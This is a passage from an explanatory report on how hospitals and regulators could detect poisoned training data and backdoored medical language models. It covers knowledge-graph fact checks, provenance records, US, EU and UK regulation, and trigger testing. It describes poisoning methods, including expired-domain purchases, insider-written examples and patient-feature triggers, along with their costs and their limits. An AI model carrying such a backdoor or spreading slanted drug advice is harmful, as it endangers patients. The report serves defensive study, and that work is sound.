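The graph search itself is accurate. When the researchers skipped the first step and tested the search on triplets from the graph and scrambled versions of them, 99.4 percent of the verdicts were correct. The difficulties are extracting statements from ordinary prose and working with an incomplete graph.

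NYU Langone describes the check as nearly instantaneous, usable with any model and easy to run on consumer hardware. That description seems reasonable for the graph search. But the main experiments used GPT-4 for the extraction, so a hospital that copied them would have to send passages to an outside company or find a substitute.

#### How many alarms would be false?

The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7 percent. These figures don't give the false alarm rate, the proportion of harmless passages that the check flags. Calculating that rate also requires knowing what share of the test passages were harmful.

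The published figures can be used to calculate that the check wrongly flagged about 56 percent of the harmless passages. Let h be the harmful share of the test set. The check missed 8.1 percent of harmful passages, or 0.081h of the whole set. With a precision of 80.3 percent, false alarms made up another 0.2255h. The supplement by Alber and colleagues gives 78.1 percent of all passages as correctly classified, so the two kinds of error together made up 21.9 percent of the set. The harmful share was therefore 0.219 / 0.3065, or about 71 percent, and the false alarm rate of 56 percent follows from that. If half of the passages had been harmful, the false alarm rate would have been about 23 percent, but the check would have classified 84.7 percent of all passages correctly.

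Results for a different graph and two other matching models also imply that about 71 percent of the passages were harmful. One result, labelled "Manual" without further explanation, is consistent with a test set in which half the passages were harmful and a false alarm rate of 22 percent. That rate may be achievable under some conditions, but the widely quoted 91.9 percent figure goes with the higher false alarm rate.

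In such a test set, a program that flagged every passage would have an F1 score of 83 percent, so a score of 85.7 percent is only slightly better than flagging everything. With another graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), recall was even higher, at 94.5 percent, but by the same calculation the check flagged about 92 percent of harmless passages.

Harmful passages should be much rarer in actual use than in the test. The table applies both false alarm rates to 10,000 passages, assuming the check performs as well as it did in the test.

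| Harmful passages | Caught | False alarms at 23% | Share of flags that are correct | False alarms at 56% | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,595 | 1,130 | 80% | 2,820 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 2,030 | 31% | 5,080 | 15% |
| 100 | 92 | 2,230 | 4% | 5,590 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 2,250 | 0.4% | 5,640 | 0.2% |

With 100 harmful passages, at least 24 of every 25 flags would be false. Longer answers are more likely to cause false alarms because they contain more statements. If the check had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each true statement, an answer with ten true statements would have a 65 percent chance of causing a false alarm.

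#### New treatments and other gaps

Many false alarms are true statements missing from the graph. A drug approved last month has no entry yet, so the check would reject a correct account of its use. Because the check reverses negative statements, it can also accept false claims. If the graph doesn't say that the new drug treats a disease, the check accepts the false claim that it does not. An attacker could use this gap to discredit a new treatment.

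*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) studied how such gaps affect the checking of medical answers based on retrieved documents. The smaller of its two graphs covered 62.7 percent of the concept pairs in the answers, and the larger covered 94.2 percent. The checker labelled 34.2 percent of statements as contradicted with the smaller graph and 25.2 percent with the larger one. Coverage was probably not the only cause of this difference, because the graphs also recorded different kinds of relations, and the smaller graph gave a lower rate than the larger one for one of the three models that wrote the answers.

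Their remedy is to use the graph only when it strongly contradicts a statement that the retrieved text seems to support. In one example, the text did not mention that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition, in children with viral infections. A language model that checked only the text was 93 percent confident that the text supported giving these children aspirin. The graph gave the claim very little support, and the combined check rejected it. The rule applied to about 12 percent of the statements that the software could match to the graph. Where adding the graph changed the verdict, human reviewers agreed with the new verdict 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for the check without the graph.

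A check can also treat an unmatched statement as unknown. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, label a statement "unverifiable" if they cannot find its concepts in the graph, and leave it out of the score. Their scores agreed better with clinicians' judgements than other automatic measures did. They used UMLS, in which Alber and colleagues had found too few direct relations, but also followed indirect paths between concepts. Leaving out unmatched statements avoids false alarms about new drugs but leaves false claims about those drugs unchecked.

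The graph may also contain false information. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could manipulate graphs built from medical papers. Adding one fake abstract moved 71.3 percent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten in a ranking of likely relations. BIOS is also built from published papers, so a fraudulent study could enter both a model's training data and the graph used to check its answers.

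#### True statements that harm a patient

Even a complete and accurate graph would miss advice that is wrong only for a particular patient, because the check compares the answer with general medical knowledge and does not use the patient's record. The check would accept the true statement "Ibuprofen may treat joint pain" in an answer to someone who takes warfarin. It would therefore be a weak defence against a backdoor triggered by a patient feature, unless the answer also made a false general claim.

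Doses and timing cause a similar problem. Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients normally take it once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. A triplet linking methotrexate to rheumatoid arthritis as a possible treatment is the same whether the text gives a weekly or a daily dose.

Checking an answer against a graph of facts does not catch harmful omissions, because the check tests only the statements the answer contains. Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks a chatbot for help, and it replies that acid reflux can cause chest pain and that antacids relieve reflux. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. Catching this would require a separate list of what an answer must include for each kind of emergency.

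### Using flags to prompt a review

A check need not block the answers it flags. It could instead prompt a clinician to look again, so a false alarm would take a little time and a correct one might prevent an injury. This is a fair answer to the objection that the check would suppress good advice about new treatments.

At two minutes per review, checking the flags on 10,000 passages, 100 of them harmful, would still take about 77 hours at the lower false alarm rate and 189 hours at the higher one. Reviewers would find at most 92 of the harmful passages, and after dozens of false alarms in a row they might start approving everything. Patients using a chatbot at home have no reviewer, and they would soon ignore a warning that appeared on up to half of all harmless answers.

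Review is more practical if the check covers fewer statements. A hospital could limit the check to dangerous drug combinations, or use the graph only for strong contradictions, as Ji and colleagues do. It could also count flags by topic without reviewing each one. A sudden rise in flags about one drug after a model update would be a good reason to investigate, even if most individual flags were false.

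## What can records of where data came from prove?

Filters and fact checks have to separate false medical text from true, which is difficult when both are fluent. A hospital can also check a model's provenance, meaning where the model and its training data came from and who has changed them since. This check doesn't require medical knowledge, but it does require records that were made when the model and data were created or changed, and that an attacker could not alter without being detected.

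### How the records work

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Identical files have the same hash, and even a small change to a file produces a different one. If someone changes "weekly" to "daily" in one of 5,000 training examples about methotrexate, the hash of the whole file changes. The developer can use hashes to find the changed example only if they also hashed each example separately.

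A hash offers no protection if an attacker can replace it along with the file, so publishers add a digital signature. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing AI models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, so one signature can cover the weights, the settings and any data sets supplied with them. The chip maker NVIDIA uses this standard to sign each version of its models.

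A dated snapshot is a copy of a data set fixed at one moment, so a developer can later establish exactly what a model learned from. A contribution log lists who added or changed each item, and when. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, gives advice on both. It recommends that whoever changes the data sign the revision, and that the log be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. One way to achieve this is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would then have to rewrite all the later ones, and the log would no longer match copies held elsewhere.

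A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines the software version as a "nested inventory", because a component on the list can have its own list. In July 2026, an international group of agencies updated the general requirements in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Two months earlier, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed further entries for AI systems, including the hash of the model file, the earlier models it derives from, and the hash, sources, collection method and processing of each data set.

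### Tampering that records expose

Suppose a developer releases an open model trained largely on web text. A vendor downloads it, fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples written by staff at a partner hospital, and sells the resulting assistant to other hospitals.

If an intruder swaps the model file on its way from the vendor, the buyer can detect the swap by hashing the files it received and comparing the hashes with the vendor's signed list. The vendor can check its own download of the open model in the same way. Such handovers are common because the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the one that puts it into use, according to OpenSSF. The check also doesn't depend on inspecting the weights, which would not reveal malicious code, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

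A valid signature shows who signed the file only if the buyer knows whose key it is. The OMS standard allows publishers to use certificates they issued to themselves. Someone who republishes an altered model can therefore sign it too, and the check will succeed unless the buyer has specified whose signature to expect. The developer's signature will also be valid if an employee edited the weights before the developer signed them.

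The hospital usually can't repeat the vendor's check on the open model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the assistant's hash will differ from the open model's even if everyone is honest. The hospital has to trust the vendor's bill of materials to identify the starting model. If the vendor delivers the original model with a separate adapter, the hospital can check the original itself.

An edited data set is also easy to detect. Suppose clinicians approve the 5,000 examples, the vendor signs a snapshot, and an intruder then changes 200 answers. The hash will no longer match when the vendor starts training. The NSA and its partners advise stopping the run at that point and auditing the whole database. A comparison with the snapshot will identify the changed examples, but it cannot reveal anything that happened before the snapshot.

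Hashes can also protect data sets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker might buy an expired domain on such a list and change its content. The NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the publisher of the list adds a hash for each item, developers can discard any item that has changed since. But they will also discard pages whose owners have corrected a mistake or updated a menu.

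### False data with valid records

Suppose the open model's training data included a web article claiming that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe to take together. The developer correctly recorded the article's address, collection date and hash. The hash can reveal later changes to the article, but it cannot expose this error because the article was false when it was published. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, which are signed details about a file's origin and editing. Credentials help to show whether content is authentic but cannot show whether it is true.

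A snapshot can preserve an error that people have since corrected. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month at known times. If an attacker inserts a false statement shortly before Wikipedia copies the article, the statement will remain in the snapshot, with a valid hash, after editors have removed it from the live page. The NSA and its partners suggest copying pages in random order or delaying the release until someone has reviewed recent edits, but they concede that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

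For ordinary web crawls, they recommend looking for agreement between sources. A developer might trust an image and caption pair only if it appears on many websites. A similar rule for medical claims would force an attacker to plant the same claim widely. That may not be difficult, since Graf and colleagues' estimates suggest that one person with automated tools could post several thousand comments. The rule would also exclude accurate information about a rare disease or a new drug if only a few sites carried it.

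An authorised insider who adds manipulated data leaves records as valid as those for any other data. Suppose an employee of the partner hospital, whose job includes writing training examples, adds 200 that favour a certain drug. The log shows the employee's name, the correct date and a genuine signature. In the fake-patient scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, every clinician and note-taking program accurately records what a visitor said, and the records correctly show who wrote the notes.

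| Tampering | Relevant record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model file after release | Signed list of file hashes | Mismatch |
| Someone edits the examples after approval | Hash of the approved snapshot | Mismatch |
| A developer collects a false web article | Address, date and hash of the page | All valid |
| An authorised employee writes false examples | Signed entries in the contribution log | All valid |

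Provenance records can show that data came from the stated source and has not changed since, but judging whether the source was right requires medical knowledge. A vendor that advertises "verified data" may have confirmed only where the data came from, so a hospital should ask who checked the content and how.

### Tracing, removal and notice

Valid records become useful once someone suspects a problem. Suppose a pharmacist notices that the assistant recommends one drug unusually often, and the vendor uses the records to trace some of the training examples to one employee. At two minutes per example, a reviewer could read that employee's 200 examples in under 7 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 5,000.

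Grouping the examples by author may expose a pattern before anyone complains. Suppose 25 employees write 200 examples each. The attacker recommends the drug in 50 examples, and the other 24 employees recommend it in 10 each. The overall rate rises only from 5 to 5.8 percent, but the attacker's rate is 25 percent. A specialist might have a good reason for such a high rate, so it would justify a closer look rather than an accusation. Abtahi and colleagues name an audit of the fine-tuning data as the main defence against an insider who slants a language model's drug recommendations. For the fake patients, they suggest looking for patterns over time.

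Deleting the false examples from the data set does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them. But with a snapshot and a log, the vendor can go back to the open model and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect's examples. The retrained model also serves as a matched clean control, which a hospital testing a finished model usually lacks. If the retrained model does not favour the drug and the original does, the suspect's examples are the probable cause. Repeating pretraining to remove one web article would usually cost far too much, so the developer would have to rely on further training or on checking answers.

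The bill of materials is most useful when the fault is in a shared component. If one hospital finds the fault in the supplier's model in scenario D1, the others can search their own lists for the same model and stop using it, much as pharmacies recall a medicine by its batch number. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives faster response to such breaches as one purpose of these lists.

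A search by hash would miss models fine-tuned from the faulty one, because each has its own hash. To find them, a hospital needs the lineage entry, which names the models a product derives from. In the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks. They add that it is hard to document after extensive retraining or after several models have been merged.

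None of this begins until somebody finds the fault. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to security tools, such as those that scan for known vulnerabilities. Those tools can't warn a hospital about a false medical claim that nobody has reported. The NSA and its partners also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their systems are free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could sign such a certificate in good faith.

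### When the records are missing

Web corpora are the hardest to document. A developer can hash a fixed copy of a large corpus, but Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing becomes difficult for very large data sets and collections of documents in shared storage. A crawl also has no trusted original to compare the collected pages with. Even a complete list of addresses would not show who wrote billions of the pages. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot examine it properly. Few hospitals could follow this advice strictly, since the open models available to them were usually trained on web text.

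Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. They propose keeping these entries in the bill of materials and marking them as "known unknowns", so that a buyer can see what the supplier has withheld. A supplier could also answer specific questions without publishing everything. US government contractors, for example, already have to certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies. A hospital might likewise ask whether a model's training data included a certain retracted study, or request an outside assessment, but it would still have to trust the supplier or the assessor.

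The G7 list is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson doubt that it can serve as a minimum standard. Some of its entries, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two vendors could fill them in differently. If a hospital used the list to compare two products, the differences it found might then reflect how the vendors filled in the entries more than how their data differ.

For older data, the records may be lost, or whoever cleaned or filtered the data may never have kept any. A hash made today can only show whether the file changes from now on. Undocumented data can still spread widely, as two public data sets on stroke and diabetes show. Both come from Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning, and researchers have used them to build models. These models predict disease and are not language models. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical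 models for stroke and diabetes* reports that a doctoral student named Gibson searched for the source of the data and found no information.

The resulting study, *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), found no information on when, where, why or how the data was collected. Neither dataset met any of nine criteria for documenting provenance, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university behind the study. ThePrint reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them. Journals have since retracted several of these studies. In July 2026, the stroke data was still online, and a new preprint justified using it partly on the grounds that it was "widely adopted", according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). No one has shown that the data was poisoned, but a poisoned dataset could have spread the same way.

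### Does privacy law prevent audits?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws can protect an attacker, citing HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Detecting hundreds of fake patients who tell scripted stories requires comparing many patients' records. In their view, the law restricts such comparisons unless the patients consent or the hospital has a clear legal basis, and the evidence for that basis may come only from the comparison itself.

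A hospital that audits its training data as routine safety work, however, would not need prior evidence of a particular attack. Abtahi and colleagues write that HIPAA permits the use of records for health care operations and research under certain conditions, such as removing identities or obtaining approval from an ethics board. For the GDPR, they cite legitimate interests and public interest in public health as legal grounds. They conclude that the difficulties are operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers, but caution that their reading is not legal advice.

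The European grounds have limits. Health data has extra protection, so a legitimate interest is not enough alone, and public authorities cannot rely on that ground for their official tasks. The public health ground needs support in EU or national law. A public hospital with a good reason for an audit might therefore still need a lawyer to find the right legal basis. Abtahi and colleagues also point to GDPR restrictions on automated analysis with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Refusing to treat a patient would clearly have such an effect, but leaving a suspicious record out of a training set without changing the patient's care probably would not.

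The strength of the privacy objection also depends on the audit. Patient privacy is a weak objection to a contribution log, because checking which employee wrote which training examples mainly involves data about staff. Searching one hospital's notes for scripted stories involves many patients' records but no outside organisation. The objection is strongest for audits that combine identifiable records from several hospitals, which would require agreements between the hospitals and a good deal of legal work. Abtahi and colleagues report that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk, which suggests that caution deters them at least as much as the law does.

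#### Auditing without sharing records

Hospitals can answer some questions together without exchanging records. The NSA and its partners recommend several privacy-preserving techniques for AI data, though they warn that the computation required may limit their use. In secure multi-party computation, organisations calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients bled after taking warfarin with ibuprofen. A hospital with two cases splits that number into three random pieces that add up to two, such as 41, −56 and 17. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their counts. Each hospital then publishes the sum of the pieces it holds. These sums add up to the total number of cases but don't reveal any single hospital's count.

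Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can work out whether a particular patient is included. In the earlier illustration, where a poisoned model injured 15 patients a month across 100 hospitals, this noise could hide the injuries if each hospital added its own. With a common privacy setting, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, but the noise in the total of 100 counts has a standard deviation of about 14, nearly as large as the number of injuries. If the hospitals first compute the total securely and add noise once, the standard deviation stays at about 1.4, and the injuries would be much easier to see against the usual number of bleeds.

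These methods work best when someone already knows what to count. Searching for fake patients is more open-ended because it means finding unusual similarities between stories. An analyst could do this with names and other identifying details masked, since the scripted phrases would remain. However, a rare disease may still identify a patient after masking, and masking too much may hide the similarities.

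Some privacy techniques make audits harder. The NSA and its partners list federated learning, in which hospitals train a model jointly while their records stay on site, as a way to protect data. Abtahi and colleagues warn that it also obscures which hospital sent a harmful update. Hospitals could reduce this problem by signing a hash of every update and keeping the update sealed. If the model later behaved suspiciously, investigators could open the sealed updates and use the hashes to confirm that no hospital had replaced its update. They would still have to work out which update caused the harm, and the hospital that signed it might not have known that its data had been poisoned.

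## What must be shown before clinical use, and what more is proposed?

A vendor's legal duties depend mainly on whether its product counts as a medical device, which depends on the purpose the vendor gives it. Some vendors may therefore never have to show anyone their provenance records, and two assistants built on the same poisoned model can face very different checks.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose. The legal definition, which Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes, covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, however, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision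 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explain the conditions, all four of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional review the basis for its advice, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

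An assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about drugs and shows its sources could qualify for the exemption, in which case the FDA would not review it before sale. None of the exemption's conditions concerns training data. The exemption relies on the clinician to catch errors, but most of the physicians misled in Barrit and colleagues' experiment reported nothing unusual.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment and that its commissioner presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The exemption does not cover software for patients. The FDA's device policies still apply to patient and caregiver software that meets the definition of a device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

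#### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA discusses data poisoning in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training. It suggests that makers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies, check integrity with cryptographic hashes and consider adversarial training (training a model on hostile inputs).

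These suggestions are sensible but limited. A hash cannot expose data that was already false when hashed, and the backdoors in Anthropic's experiments survived adversarial training. The FDA wants makers, at a minimum, to test the device with malformed input and to have testers try to break into it. These tests could expose weak software, but they would not reveal that a model had learned false information about warfarin.

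The draft's general advice on data may be more useful against poisoning. The FDA recommends that makers name the sites that supplied the data, keep test data away from the developers, and generally test on data from other sites. If an insider has slanted one hospital's records, test data from another hospital should not contain the same slant.

The draft is still not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the agency's lower-priority list, to be published "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended in September, and no final version appears to have been published. But the draft already seems to affect reviews. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products that never connect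 to the internet. It does not establish which answers satisfy the reviewers.

#### Ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The most detailed account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices to market.

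The FDA would judge risk by how independently a product acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low risk, while advising someone on insulin doses would be high risk, even though the product supplies only information. Products for patients might rate higher still, because patients are less able to check the answers.

Evaluation would resemble the training of doctors. A product would first undergo standardised tests in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. More realistic trials would follow, ranging from a review of past cases to a prospective clinical study. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the model inside it, so the tests would cover changes the vendor made by fine-tuning.

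None of the ten areas Innolitics lists is a search for backdoors. Tests across patient groups could reveal a trigger based on age or dialect, and tests of contraindications could reveal a false claim about a common drug. But a product with a rarer trigger could still pass in all ten areas.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses data poisoning in binding law. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. This covers both training examples manipulated by a dishonest contributor and an open model that someone altered before the vendor downloaded it. Article 10 requires suitable data management practices, including practices that address the data's origin. It also requires datasets to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

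A drug-advice assistant would normally count as high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or above, so an outside certification organisation, called a notified body, has to assess it before sale. AI products that need such an assessment are high-risk under the AI Act.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, makers of drug-advice assistants must follow the device rules, which require risk management and protection against unauthorised access but do not mention poisoned training data.

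It is also unclear which products will count as high-risk. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, and that the industry association MedTech Europe is concerned about devices that combine AI with fixed rules. An assistant that pairs a language model with an ordinary database of drug interactions would be such a device.

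### The United Kingdom

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also treats software with a medical purpose as a device. The main regulations date from 2002 and contain no specific provision on poisoned training data.

A national commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government has accepted all of them, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) describes a shift towards oversight throughout a product's life, with authorisation in stages and closer monitoring after release. These are commitments that do not yet bind vendors. A draft plan is due in 2026 and a full one in spring 2027, according to Notícias Manhã's *Reino Unido monitora dispositivos médicos com inteligência artificial*, a Brazilian news report on a speech by the head of the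 MHRA.

The MHRA is testing some of these ideas in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which the agency and manufacturers work out how to assess AI devices. The third phase will focus on monitoring devices in use, which could help with poisoned models if the participants study deliberate attacks as well as accidental declines in performance.

### General chatbots and other gaps

A general chatbot can give the same answer about warfarin and ibuprofen as a regulated assistant, but it generally isn't a medical device in any of the three jurisdictions, because its maker offers it for any subject rather than for a medical purpose. In the EU, this means that the high-risk duties for medical devices don't apply to it either. The developer of the underlying model has separate EU duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content, but doesn't have to show that the medical answers are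 safe.

A company can move its chatbot across this boundary by advertising it as a way to check drug interactions, which gives it a medical purpose. The FDA is also considering how to treat conversations that begin with general information and end with an instruction. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference. For now, people with the fewest safeguards against a false answer often use the products that are checked least before release.

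Other gaps affect hospitals. AI note-takers may not count as medical devices, according to Innolitics, although an omission in a note can disable later safety checks. Models that academic hospitals build for themselves are also difficult to regulate, and an employee could easily poison one. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate law on such models. He thinks they should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

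Drug companies' own software is controlled differently. In October 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on software that a manufacturer distributes for use with its prescription drugs (The Legal 500, *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software*, 2026). The FDA treats the information that such software gives users about the drug as part of the drug's labelling. The guidance would generally not cover an independent vendor's assistant, even if an employee had secretly slanted it towards one company's product.

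### What hospitals are asked to do

When regulators do not review a product, much of the checking falls to the hospital. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

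The guidance does not list manipulated training data among its seven headings, but it could still help because it encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an outside organisation. That organisation could notice a pattern in injuries that are too scattered for any one hospital to recognise it.

In their October 2026 review, Goh and colleagues propose more specific checks and specify who should do each. Developers would document the origin of the data and every change to the model. The hospital's IT security team would verify those records and have the model tested for backdoors. A clinical committee would then evaluate its medical performance on realistic local cases. If a model with sound data records fails the later checks, the hospital should escalate the failure instead of just rejecting the model, since it may indicate a sophisticated attack. A model that passes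 should start with a narrow, clearly defined task.

The backdoor test is the hardest of these for a hospital to carry out, because existing methods are unproven on medical advice. Goh and colleagues also expect complex clinical cases to expose manipulated reasoning better than exam questions do. That is plausible for a false belief that affects many decisions, but less so for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Goh and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and call for trials in real health systems.

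### An assurance case for a drug-advice assistant

An assurance case shows which checks someone has made, as a checklist does, but also explains how each piece of evidence supports a stated claim, so that a reader can find the weak points. The example below uses the assistant discussed under provenance, which a vendor built by fine-tuning an open model on 5,000 examples from a partner hospital. All the thresholds are invented, and no regulator requires a case in this form.

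#### The claim and its limits

The hospital might accept the following claim: *When clinicians ask about interactions, doses or contraindications in adults, this version of the assistant gives harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, and in fewer than 1 in 100 answers about any listed group of patients.*

The limit for each group prevents a good average from hiding a fault that mainly affects one group. If care-home residents account for 1 in 50 questions, the assistant could give harmful advice in 4 percent of answers about them and raise the overall rate by only 0.08 percentage points.

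The hospital also restricts the assistant to the 300 drugs prescribed there most often, and excludes its use for pregnancy and cancer treatment. Patients cannot use the assistant, and it cannot place orders or change records. These restrictions reduce the possible harm and make testing more manageable, since 300 drugs form only about 45,000 pairs.

The case should also state its assumptions. One is that the prescribing software's interaction alerts come from a source independent of the assistant's vendor. If the vendor supplied both, the same false data could affect the assistant and the alerts meant to catch its mistakes.

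#### Evidence on the origin of the data

The vendor provides signed hashes of the model files, the identity of the open model, and a log showing who wrote each of the 5,000 examples and who reviewed the medical content. These records would expose later tampering, but would not show that an authorised author had written a false example.

The vendor could look for such an author by repeating the fine-tuning. With 25 authors, it would train 25 extra versions, each without one author's examples, and ask them all the same questions. If leaving out one author's examples sharply reduced recommendations for a certain drug, the vendor would have a reason to read those examples. The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a drug beforehand, but several authors working together could defeat it. It would also miss a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the questions, and any manipulation already in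 the open model.

#### Hidden tests by an independent party

A tester with no financial interest in the product writes questions that the vendor never sees. Otherwise, the vendor could train the assistant on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would mean little. In its draft guidance, the FDA similarly asks for evidence that test data is separate from development.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when the assistant is an online service, because they pass through the vendor's computers. The tester could ask for a sealed copy of the assistant to run elsewhere, or replace the questions after each use.

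A tester can look for patient-based triggers by changing one detail at a time. If the tester picks 100 dangerous drug combinations and 30 patient features, such as living in a care home, asking about each combination once with no feature and once with each feature takes 3,100 questions. If the warfarin backdoor always works and the lists include its drug combination and trigger, this test will produce the false answer. In the earlier example, 1 in 25,000 ordinary cases contained the trigger and both drugs, so a random sample of 3,100 cases would have only a 12 percent chance of including one.

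Repeating each question helps detect less reliable backdoors. Three attempts would miss a backdoor that works 60 percent of the time in about 6 percent of cases. Testing for triggers that combine two features requires another 43,500 questions, which is still feasible for software. No amount of repetition would detect a trigger that relies on a feature missing from the list or on a nonsense phrase that only the attacker knows.

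#### Tests of decisions

Tian and Rizoiu's experiments showed that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make worse decisions, so the tester also presents complete tasks. For example, a doctor might ask for a pain-relief plan for a care-home resident with a sore knee and mention warfarin only in the medication list. Specialists then judge the whole plan, including anything it leaves out.

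Some of these tests should include clinicians, half using the assistant and half using their usual reference sources. This could reveal an assistant that steers doctors towards a drug over several replies, as Xia and colleagues' counselling model did, or one that persuades them to ignore a correct suspicion. But 40 clinicians with 20 cases each would make only 800 decisions, so the test would probably miss a rare trigger.

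#### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the assistant processes real cases, but the clinicians treating the patients do not see its output. The FDA calls this shadow deployment. Innolitics lists it as the second of the agency's five forms of clinical confirmation, ranked by rigour and by how far they expose patients to the product.

The hospital could test the assistant on real questions that clinicians already send to its pharmacists, since nobody would put questions to a system whose answers they cannot see. Software would pass each question to the assistant with the same parts of the patient's record, and reviewers would later compare the two answers.

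Reading 20,000 answers at two minutes each would take 667 hours. If software selected the 5 percent that seemed to disagree with the pharmacist, reviewers could read those in about 33 hours. They should also read a random sample of the others, because the software may miss a disagreement and the pharmacist may be wrong.

Real cases include combinations of details that no tester thought of. At the same invented rate of 1 in 25,000, a silent trial with 20,000 questions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one that activates the warfarin backdoor. The trial could also expose a subtle preference for one drug. Each recommendation might be medically acceptable, and so pass a test of right and wrong answers, but the assistant would recommend the drug much more often than the pharmacists did.

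The trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the advice, or what the assistant would write if they asked follow-up questions. It would also miss a backdoor triggered by a date after the trial ends.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

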